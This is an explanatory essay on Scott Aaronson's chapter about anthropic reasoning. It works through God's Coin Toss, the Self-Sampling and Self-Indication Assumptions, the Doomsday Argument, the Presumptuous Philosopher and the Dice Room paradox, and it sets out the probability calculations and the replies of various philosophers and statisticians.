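# Scott Aaronson's "Fun with the Anthropic Principle": the Doomsday Argument, the Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions, and anthropic computing

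## The chapter and its first puzzle: what your own existence tells you

*Fun with the Anthropic Principle* (2013) is chapter 18 of *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, a book by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He considers what a person can infer from the fact that they exist. He begins with a puzzle about a coin toss, then discusses the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to reason about human extinction. Finally, he works out what a computer could do if its user could ignore every outcome in which they died.

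"Anthropic principle" is a loose label. In *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) counted more than twenty principles under that name, many with several conflicting definitions. They share the idea of a selection effect. Bostrom's example is a fishing net that cannot catch fish shorter than 20 cm. A hundred fish from such a net will all be 20 cm or longer, so they are no evidence of how small the fish in the lake can be. Similarly, people can only find themselves on a planet where observers could arise, so what they see around them is a biased sample of what exists.

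The chapter began as lecture 17 of a course Aaronson taught at the University of Waterloo in autumn 2006. On the course page, *PHYS771 Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2006), he promised to end each session with a concrete puzzle for students to consider before the next. The puzzle at the end of *PHYS771 Lecture 16* was the coin toss. He posted the notes for lecture 17 on his blog on 24 July 2008 (*Archive for July, 2008*). The book version, which he revised with his student Alex Arkhipov, came out in 2013.

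### Bayes's theorem and God's Coin Toss

In *PHYS771 Lecture 17* Aaronson told the class that he wanted to make them queasy about Bayes's theorem, and that the way to do it was to take the theorem very seriously as an account of how to reason about the world. The theorem itself is short:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability you give the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. P(E | H) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(H | E) is the posterior, your probability for the hypothesis afterwards. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Multiplying both sides by P(E) proves the theorem, because each side is then the probability that H and E are both true.

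Nobody disputes the algebra of Bayes' theorem, but the theorem assumes that you have a prior, which is open to question. Aaronson imagines a newborn infant who assigns some probability to living on the third planet from the local star and some to living on the fourth, and he concedes that this is a bit of a fiction.

God's Coin Toss, a puzzle Aaronson took from Bostrom, makes the fiction harder to maintain. At the beginning of time, God flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, God makes two rooms, one with a red-haired person and one with a green-haired person. If it lands tails, God makes one room with a red-haired person. Nobody else exists, everyone knows the set-up, and each room has a mirror. You wake, look in the mirror and see red hair. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

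One answer is 1/2. The coin was fair and there was going to be a red-haired person either way, so red hair seems to tell you nothing. Bayes's theorem gives a different answer if, in the heads world, you were equally likely to be either of the two people:

- P(red | heads) = 1/2 and P(red | tails) = 1
- P(red) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 3/4
- P(heads | red) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

Heads becomes less likely because, if the coin had landed heads, you could have had green hair. With a hundred green-haired people instead of one, the same calculation would give heads a probability of 1/102.

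Bostrom argues that the casual route to 1/2 cannot be right as it stands. Before you look in the mirror, you know that green hair would prove heads, so seeing it would raise your probability for heads to 1. Seeing red hair must therefore lower that probability. Anyone who says 1/2 both before looking and after seeing red hair is incoherent, provided they thought green hair was possible. One of Aaronson's students pointed out a way to reject that condition: you could insist that red hair is part of your essence, so that no green-haired person could have been you. The likelihood of red hair is then 1 in both worlds, and seeing it changes nothing. Aaronson wanted a justification for 1/2 that did not need a prior commitment about hair.

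You can defend the answer of 1/2 by changing the probability you start with. The heads world has twice as many people, so suppose you are twice as likely to exist there. Before you look in the mirror, heads then has probability 2/3 and tails 1/3. Seeing red hair multiplies the heads figure by 1/2 and the tails figure by 1, which leaves both at 1/3, so the posterior probability of heads is 1/2. Bostrom's charge of incoherence doesn't apply here, because you do change your mind at the mirror, from 2/3 to 1/2.

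### The two assumptions

The answer 1/3 rests on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if someone drew a world according to the prior and then drew you at random from the observers in that world. The answer 1/2 comes from adding the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you treat your existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. Both names are Bostrom's. Later writers often combine the SIA and the random draw into a single rule. For example, Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) defines the SIA as reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist.

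Aaronson pictures the SIA, taken literally, as a "warehouse full of souls" from which each world takes as many souls as it has bodies to fill. A crowded world takes more, so any given soul has a better chance of being picked. A reader called Luca had already built a model of this in the comments on the previous lecture, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 16* (2008). His model first assigns "me" at random to one of three possible people, the red-haired person in the tails world or either of the two people in the heads world, and then flips the coin. Half the time I do not exist. Each of the three ways of existing has probability 1/6. Two of them come with red hair, one under heads and one under tails, so having red hair leaves heads and tails equally likely. Luca did not endorse the model, since he thought any argument that starts by treating oneself as a random person was plainly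 fallacious. Aaronson replied jokingly that the trouble with building up an argument in order to demolish it is that someone in the audience may demolish it first.

Both answers can be explained without souls. Imagine that God runs the experiment 1,000 times and gets 500 heads. There are now 1,000 red-haired people, 500 in heads worlds and 500 in tails worlds. Under the SIA, you could be any of them, so the answer is 1/2. The SSA counts worlds first and people only within each world, which is like choosing one person at random from each world. That yields about 250 red-haired people from heads worlds, 250 green-haired people, and 500 red-haired people from tails worlds, so the answer is 1/3. Since God flips the coin only once, the puzzle doesn't determine which count to use.

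Many cases don't require a choice between SSA and SIA. In one of Bostrom's, a hundred people sit in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, and each person has to guess the colour of their own cell. Almost everyone says that blue has a probability of 90 per cent. If all the prisoners share one probability, 90 per cent is also the only figure that prevents a bookmaker from offering bets that are certain to lose the group money. SSA and SIA agree here because the number of people is the same under every hypothesis. They differ only when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true.

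The physicist Ken Olum uses that observation to argue for the SIA. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, he imagines God flipping a coin and making ten numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails. Suppose first that God skips the coin and makes both blocks. Everyone agrees that you are then probably in the big block, and that if your room number turns out to be ten or lower, the two blocks become equally likely. Olum holds that you should treat possible observers exactly as you treat actual ones, so the same reasoning should apply when God flips the coin. A defender of the SSA will answer that with the coin only one block ever exists, so there is no pool of 1,010 people for you to have come from. The two sides seem to disagree about whether possible observers should count as actual ones do, and more arithmetic will not settle that.

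The related Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't help much either. In it, a fair coin decides whether a woman wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with a drug erasing her memory between the two wakings. When she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 under the SSA and 1/3 under the SIA, the same two fractions as before but swapped. The statistician Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the case for 1/3 conclusive, partly because of how bets on the coin would pay out. Armstrong objects that the betting arguments rely on an unstated assumption about how much each waking self cares about the others.

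### Who counts as an observer

The SSA also requires a reference class, the set of observers from which you imagine yourself to have been drawn. Bostrom shows why it matters by replacing the second occupant of the heads world with a stone. You know that you are the person in room one. A stone cannot wonder which room it is in, and you could not have found yourself being one, so the likelihood of what you see is 1 on both heads and tails, and the probability of heads is 1/2. If the second occupant is a person instead, the SSA gives 1/3. The probability of heads therefore depends on what kind of thing would be in a room you will never see. Stones are easy to exclude from the reference class, but Bostrom also considers harder cases, including chimpanzees, Neanderthals, superintelligent computers, and people who could not follow the argument.

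The SIA avoids this difficulty because it gives heads a probability of 1/2 whether or not the second occupant is in the reference class. If the second occupant is in the class, the heads world gets double weight, but your chance of being the person in room one of that world is 1/2, which cancels the doubling. If the second occupant is not in the class, neither adjustment applies.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the reference class problem is only apparent, and that any class large enough for the question gives the same substantive conclusions. They condition jointly on a person with exactly your memories existing and on that person being the one selected from the class. Their example is a woman born in Wales who knows nothing about the sizes of countries. Her birth is evidence about what proportion of people are Welsh, and widening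 the class from two countries to two larger regions only breaks that proportion into factors. The method works well when the unknown is a proportion, but in God's Coin Toss each hypothesis fixes the headcount. Under their formula, adding the stone to the class then halves the weight of heads and moves its probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

### A button to press

During the lecture, a student proposed a version of the puzzle in which your answer has consequences. God now flips a biased coin. With probability 0.9, God makes one red-haired person and a great many green-haired people, and with probability 0.1, God makes only the red-haired person. The red-haired person can press a button, which earns a cookie if there are no green-haired people and a punch in the face if there are. If you have red hair, should you press the button?

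If the crowded world has 999 green-haired people, your chance of having red hair there is 1 in 1,000 under the SSA. The crowded world then has a weight of 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 0.0009, against 0.1 for the solitary one. The probability that you are alone is 0.1 / 0.1009, or about 0.99, so you press the button. Under the SIA, the crowded world's weight is also multiplied by 1,000 for its population, which cancels the factor of 1/1,000 for your hair color. The probability that you are alone is still 0.1, so you don't press the button.

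Aaronson's comment was that this is why anyone cares about such probabilities. Armstrong goes further and argues that choosing SSA or SIA doesn't settle what to do, because your values also matter. In the button example, suppose a cookie counts as +1 and a punch as −1, and you judge the policy of pressing before God flips the coin. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from pressing and refuses. Someone who wants the highest average welfare in whichever world results divides the punch among a thousand people, expects 0.1 − 0.0009 = 0.0991, and presses. They agree on the coin's probabilities, but the first acts like a believer in the SIA and the second like a believer in the SSA. Armstrong finds no single answer for a purely selfish person, because there is more than one way to define selfishness among people who might have been one another.

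### The Earth's distance and the round moon

Aaronson accepts some anthropic reasoning. He borrows the physicist John Baez's description of it as "science on the cheap", since anyone can do the experiment of checking whether they exist at any time, though it is hard to say what they learn from it. Sometimes the answer is uncontroversial. For example, no one expects to derive the Earth's distance from the Sun, 93 million miles, from first principles. To the extent that there is an explanation, it is that a much closer planet would be too hot for life and a much more distant one too cold. Even if life had a tiny chance of starting on Venus or Mars, observers would still be far more likely to exist at roughly our distance.

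Aaronson contrasts this with a child who asks her parents why the moon is round. They tell her that if the moon were square, she would not be herself but her counterpart in a square-moon universe. Since she is herself, they say, the moon has to be round. In an earlier version, from his 2006 Stanford talk *Computational Complexity and the Anthropic Principle*, Aaronson's parents conceive him after a walk on the beach under a beautiful round moon, and if the moon had been square, he would not exist to ask about it.

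The two cases differ in whether you could have made the prediction in advance. Someone who knew that life does better at 93 million miles from the sun than at 300 million could have guessed the Earth's distance before anyone measured it. But the parents' reply wouldn't help someone who had never seen the moon predict its shape, because it would explain a square moon equally well. In Bayesian terms, the parents have written the evidence into the definition of "you", so its likelihood is 1 under every hypothesis and it can't change your belief in any of them. The student who made red hair part of his essence was doing the same thing.

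Physicists still argue over cases between these, such as why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is roughly 1/137. One student proposed applying the anthropic principle exactly when it yields a concrete prediction. Aaronson agreed that this was a possible view, but wondered what someone who held it would do if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

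## The Doomsday Argument and the price of escaping it

In God's Coin Toss, a coin decides how many people exist. In the Doomsday Argument, humanity's future decides it instead. For simplicity, Aaronson considers only two outcomes. In Doom Soon, humanity dies out soon, after 80 billion people have lived. In Doom Late, it colonizes the galaxy and 80 quadrillion people live, a million times as many. So far, almost 80 billion people have lived.

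### From 1 per cent to 99.99 per cent

The argument needs four premises:

- You have a prior for the two outcomes, based on ordinary evidence about asteroids, wars and so on. Say it gives Doom Soon 1 per cent.
- You know roughly your birth rank, meaning your place in the order in which all humans are born. It falls within the first 80 billion.
- The SSA holds, with all humans as the reference class, including future ones. You were therefore equally likely to have any birth rank.
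- A world with more people in it was no more likely to contain you.

If Doom Soon is true, you were certain to be among the first 80 billion. If Doom Late is true, your chance of that was one in a million. Bayes's theorem then gives:

- Weight of Doom Soon = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- Weight of Doom Late = 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00000099
- P(Doom Soon | your birth rank) = 0.01 / 0.01000099, or about 99.99 per cent

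Aaronson starts from equal priors, which gives Doom Soon a probability of 99.9999 per cent. In Neal's formulation, the rule for more than two outcomes is to divide the prior probability of each total N by N, drop any total smaller than your birth rank, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Under the SIA, the fourth premise is false. Doom Late has a million times as many people, so you multiply its weight by a million. This cancels the factor of 1/1,000,000 from your birth rank, since 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.99, and Doom Soon goes back to 1 per cent. Kopf, Krtouš and Page proved in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) that the two effects cancel exactly. They cancel because Doom Soon and Doom Late each contain exactly one person with your birth rank, just as each block in Olum's example of numbered rooms has exactly one room seven.

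Without the SIA, how much the argument changes your expectations depends on your prior. Kopf and colleagues tried priors that fall off as 1/N^s, where N is the total number of people who will ever live, up to an enormous limit. If s is above 2, you already expected an early end, and the argument only brings it somewhat closer. If s is below 1, you still expect a vast total after the adjustment. The argument turns an expected long future into a short one only when s is between 1 and 2.

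### Carter, Leslie, Gott and Bostrom

In his lecture, Aaronson credits the Doomsday Argument to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and dates it to 1974, which seems too early. In a 2004 talk, *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter cites his 1974 paper for the anthropic principle. He attributes the doomsday thesis mainly to the philosopher John Leslie and, in a slightly different form, to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Olum and others who credit Carter with the argument usually cite a 1983 paper. Kopf and colleagues describe Leslie as building on "largely unpublished lectures" by Carter. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* dates the idea to the early 1980s and its first publication, by Leslie, to 1989. Bostrom later gave the argument its modern Bayesian form, with the SSA as an explicit premise.

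Carter accepts the conclusion, but he doesn't think it has to mean a sudden catastrophe. Human numbers could also decline gradually, starting sooner and lasting longer. The argument limits how many people are still to come, and if the population were small, their births could be spread over a very long time.

Gott's version doesn't state a prior. He reasoned that if you look at human history from outside time, we should be somewhere in the middle, with about as many people after us as before. We have a 95 per cent chance of not being in the first or last 2.5 per cent of all people. If 80 billion people have lived so far, that puts the number still to come between about 2 billion and 3.1 trillion. Aaronson finds this intuitively appealing but weaker than the Bayesian argument, because it isn't clear what the prior is and because you may have special information that you are not in the middle.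 Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later supplied a prior, equivalent to one proportional to 1/N with no upper limit. The probabilities in that prior don't have a finite sum, but those in the resulting posterior do.

Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, objects that we have records of the past and none of the future, so we can't treat our place in time as a random draw from a known distribution. He concludes that the argument has no predictive power. The asymmetry is a good reason to distrust Gott's shortcut. It is a weaker objection to the Bayesian version, which starts from a prior because nobody knows how many people will come after us.

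### Who would have been right?

A common objection is that cavemen could have made the same argument and would have been wrong. Aaronson replies that the argument already allows for some people who use it to be wrong, since the vast majority will be right. Suppose everyone who ever lives bets that the total number of humans will be at most ten times their own birth rank. Only the first tenth of humanity loses, whether the total is 80 billion or 80 quadrillion.

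That reply depends on whom you count. Imagine 100 human histories, 1 Doom Soon and 99 Doom Late, to match the 1 per cent prior for Doom Soon. In every history, nine-tenths of people win the bet. But people with birth ranks close to ours are in effect betting on Doom Soon, and they lose in 99 of the 100 histories. The winners in Doom Late all live much later. One of Aaronson's students noticed a tension between wanting to be right yourself and wanting a policy that makes as many people as possible right.

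The science fiction writer Greg Egan made a similar point in the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 17* (2008). In his view, the argument asks you to adopt the guessing strategy that works best when every member of a civilization uses it, averaged over people not yet born. He could devise such a strategy, but he thought it would be of little use here and now. He would average only over people he can reach, such as everyone alive on Earth that day, which is enough for gambling or public health. A defender of the SSA can answer that she wants to know how probable Doom Soon is, not which strategy to choose, and that a Bayesian has to assign it some probability. But this doesn't explain why that probability should come from the SSA.

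Other people reject the random draw altogether, saying "I'm not a random person, I'm just me." Aaronson replies that this reasoning wouldn't persuade anyone to take a drug that kills 99 per cent of its users. The example shows that we sometimes treat ourselves as random members of a group, but birth rank may not be such a case. Someone considering the drug doesn't know whether they would survive it but knows what happened to others who took it, whereas you already know your birth rank and have no record of how many people other civilizations produced. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, answers that you can't infer anything about your own lifespan even from data about other people's unless you assume that you are typical. That is true, but for lifespans we have a great deal of data to which we can apply the assumption.

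Another objection is that you could not have been born at any other time. Adelstein (2024) replies in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that this confuses what is possible with what you should expect. Someone who believes everything happens by necessity should still suspect cheating when a poker player gets ten royal flushes in a row.

### What counts as human

For Neal, the biggest problem is the reference class. Bostrom had already asked about chimpanzees and Neanderthals, and Neal asks whether our descendants will still count if they put computers in their brains. He also asks why the unit should be a person. If it is an intellectual community, the argument reverses, and finding yourself in the present community makes colonizing the galaxy more likely. There were many separate communities in the past and there is one now. A collapse would produce many again, while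 a civilization that colonized the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one community.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many Bayesians do without worrying. Neal objects that a prior reflects your beliefs about the world, but deciding who counts as human is closer to an ethical judgement and shouldn't change the odds that anyone will colonize the galaxy.

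Simpson argues, as do Brewer and colleagues, that the choice of reference class is harmless because each class gives a forecast about itself. If you run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and again for the whole genus, the larger class gives you a higher birth rank and so a larger forecast, but the two forecasts don't conflict. Simpson also warns against picking a class by looking for a recent landmark, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, and counting everyone born since, because the recent past always contains a landmark.

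This removes the contradiction but changes what the argument is about. If people with computers in their brains are outside the class, a small total could mean that humans will soon turn into something else. Adelstein likewise says the conclusion would be that few people like you will ever exist, which could be true without anyone dying out.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The SIA escapes the Doomsday Argument by making the reference class irrelevant and leaving you with your prior, but it also has a consequence that is hard to accept, as Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher shows. In Aaronson's version, physicists have narrowed the final theory of physics down to two candidates, which they consider equally likely. One predicts a universe a billion times bigger, with about a billion times as many observers. (The online notes swap the theories once, giving the bigger universe to one and the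 extra observers to the other.) The physicists plan to spend many billions of dollars on a particle accelerator to find out which theory is true. A philosopher tells them not to bother, arguing that we were a billion times more likely to exist if the theory with the bigger universe is true, so the odds are a billion to one in its favor. Aaronson asks whether the philosopher should get the Nobel Prize in Physics.

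Your early birth rank cancelled the SIA's boost in the Doomsday Argument, but nothing cancels it here, because your observations are equally probable under both theories. Building the accelerator might not help either. If its results contradicted the bigger theory, with a one in a million chance of error, the philosopher would still favour that theory by a thousand to one. Neal notes that when the odds are this extreme, laboratory fraud or incompetence is always a more likely explanation for such results than the theory being false.

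Michael Brazier, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, complained that if more people are always more likely, the expected population has no bound. Aaronson replied that the SIA makes mathematical sense as long as the prior mean population is finite. For example, if your prior for n people is proportional to 1/n³, the SIA multiplies it by n to give 1/n², which still has a finite sum. A prior proportional to 1/n² would become 1/n, whose sum is infinite. Brazier had a point even about the first case, since the mean of a 1/n² distribution is infinite. And if you give any probability to an infinite population, the SIA makes it certain. Aaronson added that an idea can make sense mathematically and still be absurd on almost every other level.

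Adelstein accepts most of this. He thinks the SIA supports the existence of every possible person, and points out that some philosophers already believe in such a world for other reasons. He defends the philosopher with a story in which either all of an unimaginably large number of eggs hatch into people or only a few million do. If you find that you have hatched, you have strong evidence that they all did. Leslie had already objected to this kind of picture, arguing that we were not immaterial souls waiting for a body, so existing is not like winning a lottery we had entered. Adelstein answers that it shouldn't matter whether anyone was awake inside the eggs.

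He also argues that the SSA is just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, a believer in the SSA would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong, because we would be unlikely to come so late. And nobody should be completely certain of the SIA, so even the philosopher has a reason to wait for the experiment.

The SIA may also give some reason to worry about extinction. Adelstein discusses Katja Grace's 2010 argument, which starts from the absence of visible aliens. Some obstacle must make advanced civilizations rare. It could come early, such as the origin of complex cells, or late, destroying civilizations after they reach our stage. More people like us exist if the obstacle comes late, so the SIA makes a late one more likely. Adelstein agrees, but he doubts that this makes doom likely. In an infinite universe,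 for example, the number of people would be the same either way.

### Looking for a third option

Neal wants to drop both assumptions. Under his rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, you condition only on the fact that someone with all your memories exists. More people means more chances for such a person to exist, so the rule usually agrees with the SIA. Your memories include your birth rank, though, and a person with that rank and those memories is equally likely to exist in Doom Soon and Doom Late, so the prior stays at 1 per cent. Neal sides with the Presumptuous Philosopher when the theories differ only in how densely observers fill the universe. When they differ in the size of the universe, as in Aaronson's version, Neal thinks the case is too fantastic to support a clear conclusion.

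Simpson thinks it is a fallacy to treat your own improbable details as evidence of a large population. If all you know about a lottery is that a particular set of six numbers once came up, you can't tell how many draws there have been, because you picked out those numbers after the event. If you had chosen them beforehand, their coming up would suggest many draws. The dispute is about whether your own existence is like numbers picked out afterward or numbers chosen beforehand, and in Adelstein's egg example it is like numbers chosen beforehand.

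Adelstein also claims that every alternative to the SIA leads to the Doomsday Argument's conclusion. Suppose you don't yet know your birth rank, and you give Doom Soon a probability of 1 per cent. A late rank would prove Doom Late, so an early one must count in favour of Doom Soon, just as red hair counts against heads in God's Coin Toss. The SIA avoids the conclusion only because it makes you far more confident of Doom Late before you learn your rank.

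Adelstein illustrates how strange it is to reject the SIA by imagining a device that will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. The world faces few other dangers and will have a huge future population if it survives. Anyone who rejects the SIA should expect a 47. With Aaronson's population figures, its probability rises from 2 per cent to about 99.995 per cent. The SIA can make you confident that an unlikely past event happened if it led to more people, but it never does this for a future event. One way to avoid the strange conclusion is to leave future people out of the reference class, which is roughly what Egan does. Adelstein concedes that this blocks the argument, but asks why the people alive now should be special.

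Brewer and colleagues add the SSA's random draw to Neal's rule, which brings back the factor of 1/N in the Doomsday Argument. It also blocks the Presumptuous Philosopher, because a larger population makes you more likely to exist but less likely to be the one selected. They write that the factor "mildly downweights" very large totals, and that a strong prior can outweigh it. Whether it is mild depends on the totals you compare. A total ten times larger is downweighted by a factor of ten, but Doom Late is downweighted by a factor of a million relative to Doom Soon. You would need to favour Doom Late by a million to one beforehand to end up undecided.

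Simpson claims that a doomsday result survives even under the SIA, once you allow for many civilizations. Suppose there are a million observers and you are the 20th in your civilization. If every civilization has 20 members, there are 50,000 civilizations and so 50,000 people in your position, compared with only 1,000 if every civilization has 1,000 members. This favours small civilizations by 50 to 1. Raising the total number of observers changes nothing, he argues, because the extra people could belong to extra civilizations. Taking about 100 billion past births and 140 million new ones a year, he estimates an extinction risk of about 0.2 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over the 21st century. This is much less alarming than 99.99 per cent, mainly because he spreads his prior over a wide range of totals, but his argument still makes colonizing the galaxy extremely unlikely.

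The result depends on holding the total number of observers fixed while the size of civilizations varies. If you instead fix the number of civilizations at, say, 1,000, there are 1,000 people in your position whether each civilization has 20 members or 1,000. The SIA then gives no reason to favor small civilizations. In 2006, Neal found that the SIA also cancels the doomsday effect when there are many intelligent species. Simpson's forecast therefore needs the extra assumption that larger civilizations would not mean more observers overall, and you can't infer that from your birth rank.

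## The Dice Room: a 1 in 36 risk or 9 in 10?

Doom Soon and Doom Late each give a total number of humans but not how humanity reaches it. Aaronson's Dice Room adds a process in which a population grows quickly and faces the same small danger at every step. A madman kidnaps ten people, puts them in a room and rolls two dice. If both dice show a one (snake eyes), he murders everyone in the room and stops. Otherwise he releases them and repeats this with 100 new people, then 1,000, and so on until he rolls snake eyes. You know all this from the news, and one day he kidnaps you. How likely are you to die?

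The puzzle is a version of John Leslie's Shooting Room, which the forum post *Snake Eyes Paradox* traces to 1992. Leslie devised it to present a form of the Doomsday Argument, according to Bartha and Hitchcock's *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999). He reasoned that if the population grows by a constant factor, we should expect to be in the last generation.

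### Two answers

The obvious answer is 1/36, or about 2.8 per cent, since you die only if this roll comes up snake eyes.

The other answer comes from counting everyone who ever enters the room. If the madman stops at the group of 1,000, 110 people get out and 1,000 die. If he stops at 10,000, 1,110 get out and 10,000 die. Aaronson gives the share who die as about 8/9, but 1,000/1,110 is closer to 9/10. Most people who enter the room die there, so perhaps you should expect to die too.

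Aaronson suggests that humanity could be in the same situation as the people in the Dice Room. What he calls the Chicken Little Argument is that people have predicted doom in every generation and it has never come, so the risk to ours must be small. The opposing argument is that if the population grows exponentially until it collapses, most people who ever live will live near the end, even if the risk to each generation is small.

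A student objected that the second answer assumes you know when the madman stops, which is a fact about the future. Aaronson replied that this is harmless because the answer is about the same for every stopping point. Similarly, if an event has probability p whether B is true or false, it has probability p overall. The student answered that there are infinitely many possible stopping points here, not two, and that the madman might never roll snake eyes. Aaronson conceded that allowing unlimited rolls might complicate matters, but said there were finite versions of the problem.

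When a reader later asked for a finite example, Aaronson said he had meant Doom Soon and Doom Late. But that example has no dice, so there is no known probability for the anthropic argument to contradict. Testing the 9/10 answer requires a finite version of the Dice Room.

### A madman who runs out of people

Suppose there are only 1,110 people to kidnap, enough for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000. If the third group survives, the madman has to stop.

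| Outcome | Probability | People kidnapped | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake eyes on the first roll | 2.8% | 10 | 10 |
| Snake eyes on the second roll | 2.7% | 110 | 100 |
| Snake eyes on the third roll | 2.6% | 1,110 | 1,000 |
| No snake eyes | 91.9% | 1,110 | 0 |

On average, the madman kidnaps 10 + 100 × 35/36 + 1,000 × (35/36)² people, or about 1,052. The average number of deaths is exactly 1/36 of that, or about 29. In each of the first three rows, at least 9/10 of those kidnapped die, but those rows cover only 8 per cent of runs. Aaronson's averaging leaves out the fourth row, where everyone survives.

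The fourth row still matters when the supply of people is large enough to make snake eyes almost certain. In *Conditional Probability and the Dice Room Murders* (2015), Kevin Van Horn tried 300 groups, which gives the madman a 99.98 per cent chance of rolling snake eyes before he runs out of people. But if he has kidnapped you and you don't know which group you are in, the probability that he ever kills anyone is only about 3 per cent.

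This happens because the last possible group is about nine times as large as all the earlier groups combined. If the madman stops early, he almost certainly never kidnaps you. Being in the room is therefore strong evidence that the game went on for many rounds, and you are probably in that last group, which has a 35/36 chance of surviving. The 9/10 answer uses the probability of a murder from before you knew that he had kidnapped you.

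### Why no prior gives 9/10

In a second post, *Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders* (2015), Van Horn proved the result without assuming a finite supply. Imagine that everyone has a place in one of the groups before the first roll, whether or not the madman ever gets that far. Let π(t) be your probability of belonging to group t. To enter the room in group t, you need the first t − 1 rolls to miss snake eyes. To die there, you also need the next roll to hit. So:

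- P(kidnapped) = the sum over all t of π(t) × (35/36)^(t−1)
- P(die) = the sum over all t of π(t) × (35/36)^(t−1) × 1/36

The second sum is 1/36 of the first, so P(die | kidnapped) = 1/36 whatever values π(t) takes.

You can also split the problem by the roll on which the madman stops. If he stops on roll t and you were among his victims, the probability that you were in the last group is:

π(t) / (π(1) + π(2) + … + π(t))

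If you took part and the game stopped on roll t, your chance of having died is about 9/10 for every t only if π(t), your chance of being in group t, keeps growing tenfold forever. That is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose instead that you have a 1/2 chance of being in the first group, 1/4 of being in the second, 1/8 of being in the third, and so on. If you took part and the game stopped on the third roll, your chance of having died is (1/8) / (7/8) = 1/7. Van Horn showed that averaging these chances over all the stopping points, with the correct weights, gives 1/36 again.

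Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023), in *The Snake Eyes Paradox*, consider a version in which the groups double in size, so that about half the players die instead of nine-tenths. A player's prior might be equal for each of the first trillion places in the queue and gradually lower for later ones. His chance of dying if he plays is then 1/36, and it stays 1/36 if the prior is made flatter by replacing the trillion with any larger number.

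### If the supply is infinite

Van Horn's proof depends on countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability. Under this axiom, if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. This means a person can't be equally likely to be in every place in an infinite queue. The probabilities of the places must add up to 1, but they would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were the same positive number.

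Bartha and Hitchcock analyze the game with and without the axiom. Their player, George, is in the room waiting for the roll and gives himself a 1/36 chance of dying. His mother, Tracy, hears that George played and that the game has ended. She reasons that nine-tenths of the players died and that she knows nothing that distinguishes George from the others, so his chance of having died is 9/10. Yet both were certain from the start that the game would end, so learning that it had ended shouldn't have changed the probability.

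With countable additivity, Tracy is wrong. Her prior has to favour early places in the queue, by exactly enough to bring her answer down to 1/36. Bartha and Hitchcock found this unsatisfying, since she has no reason to think that George's place was early. So they built a second model, using infinitesimals (numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number) to give every place the same chance. In this model, George and Tracy are both right. George's chance of dying is 1/36 given only that he plays, and 9/10 given also that the game ends. These figures are consistent because learning that George plays lowers the probability that the game ever ends from 1 to 5/162, or about 3 per cent, and 5/162 × 9/10 = 1/36.

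This extends Van Horn's 300-group result to infinitely many groups, where it is much harder to believe. George was certain that someone would eventually roll snake eyes, but on entering the room he becomes 97 per cent sure that nobody ever will. Neal referred Aaronson to Bartha and Hitchcock's paper in a comment on Aaronson's blog. He regarded the puzzle as a technical error, since it disappears with any finite supply of people, and thought the strange results of giving up countable additivity were reason enough to keep countable additivity.

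Keeping it also causes a problem, according to *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*. If the players all have the same information, they should presumably have the same prior. Suppose each thinks they have a 1 per cent chance of being in the first group of ten. A bookmaker offers 10,000 of them a bet that pays $99 to anyone in that group and costs everyone else $1. Each player considers the bet fair, but at most ten can win, so together they are certain to lose at least $9,000.

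The paper also finds a problem with the infinitesimal model. Judging by the dice, the chance that George's group survives and the next group dies should be 35/36 × 1/36, or about 2.7 per cent, but the model implies 1/360, or about 0.3 per cent. The low figure makes sense in a finite game, because George is probably in the last group and there is no next roll, but in an infinite game there is always a next roll unless George's group dies.

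Aaronson traces the paradox to the expected number of players, which is infinite because each new group is ten times larger and only slightly less likely to play. Any game that ends still has a finite number of players. If the players instead survived only on double six, the average game would have about 1.38 players (starting from a first group of one), and the paradox would disappear. Aaronson doubts that anyone will find a fully satisfying solution to the infinite version. But for any population that could actually exist, the answer is 1/36.

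### Is humanity in the Dice Room?

If 1/36 is correct, the Dice Room seems to count against the Doomsday Argument. In *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson called it an explicit counter-example. He reported that Leslie accepted this but replied that we don't have the kind of knowledge about our own future that the players have about the dice. Leslie thought the difference had to do with determinism. He argued that if the fall of the dice was already fixed, you should expect disaster, because over 90 per cent of the people in your situation meet with it. Bartha and Hitchcock answer that George can't conclude from determinism alone that his game is one of those fixed to end. The averages in the three-group example are also the same whether or not the rolls were already determined.

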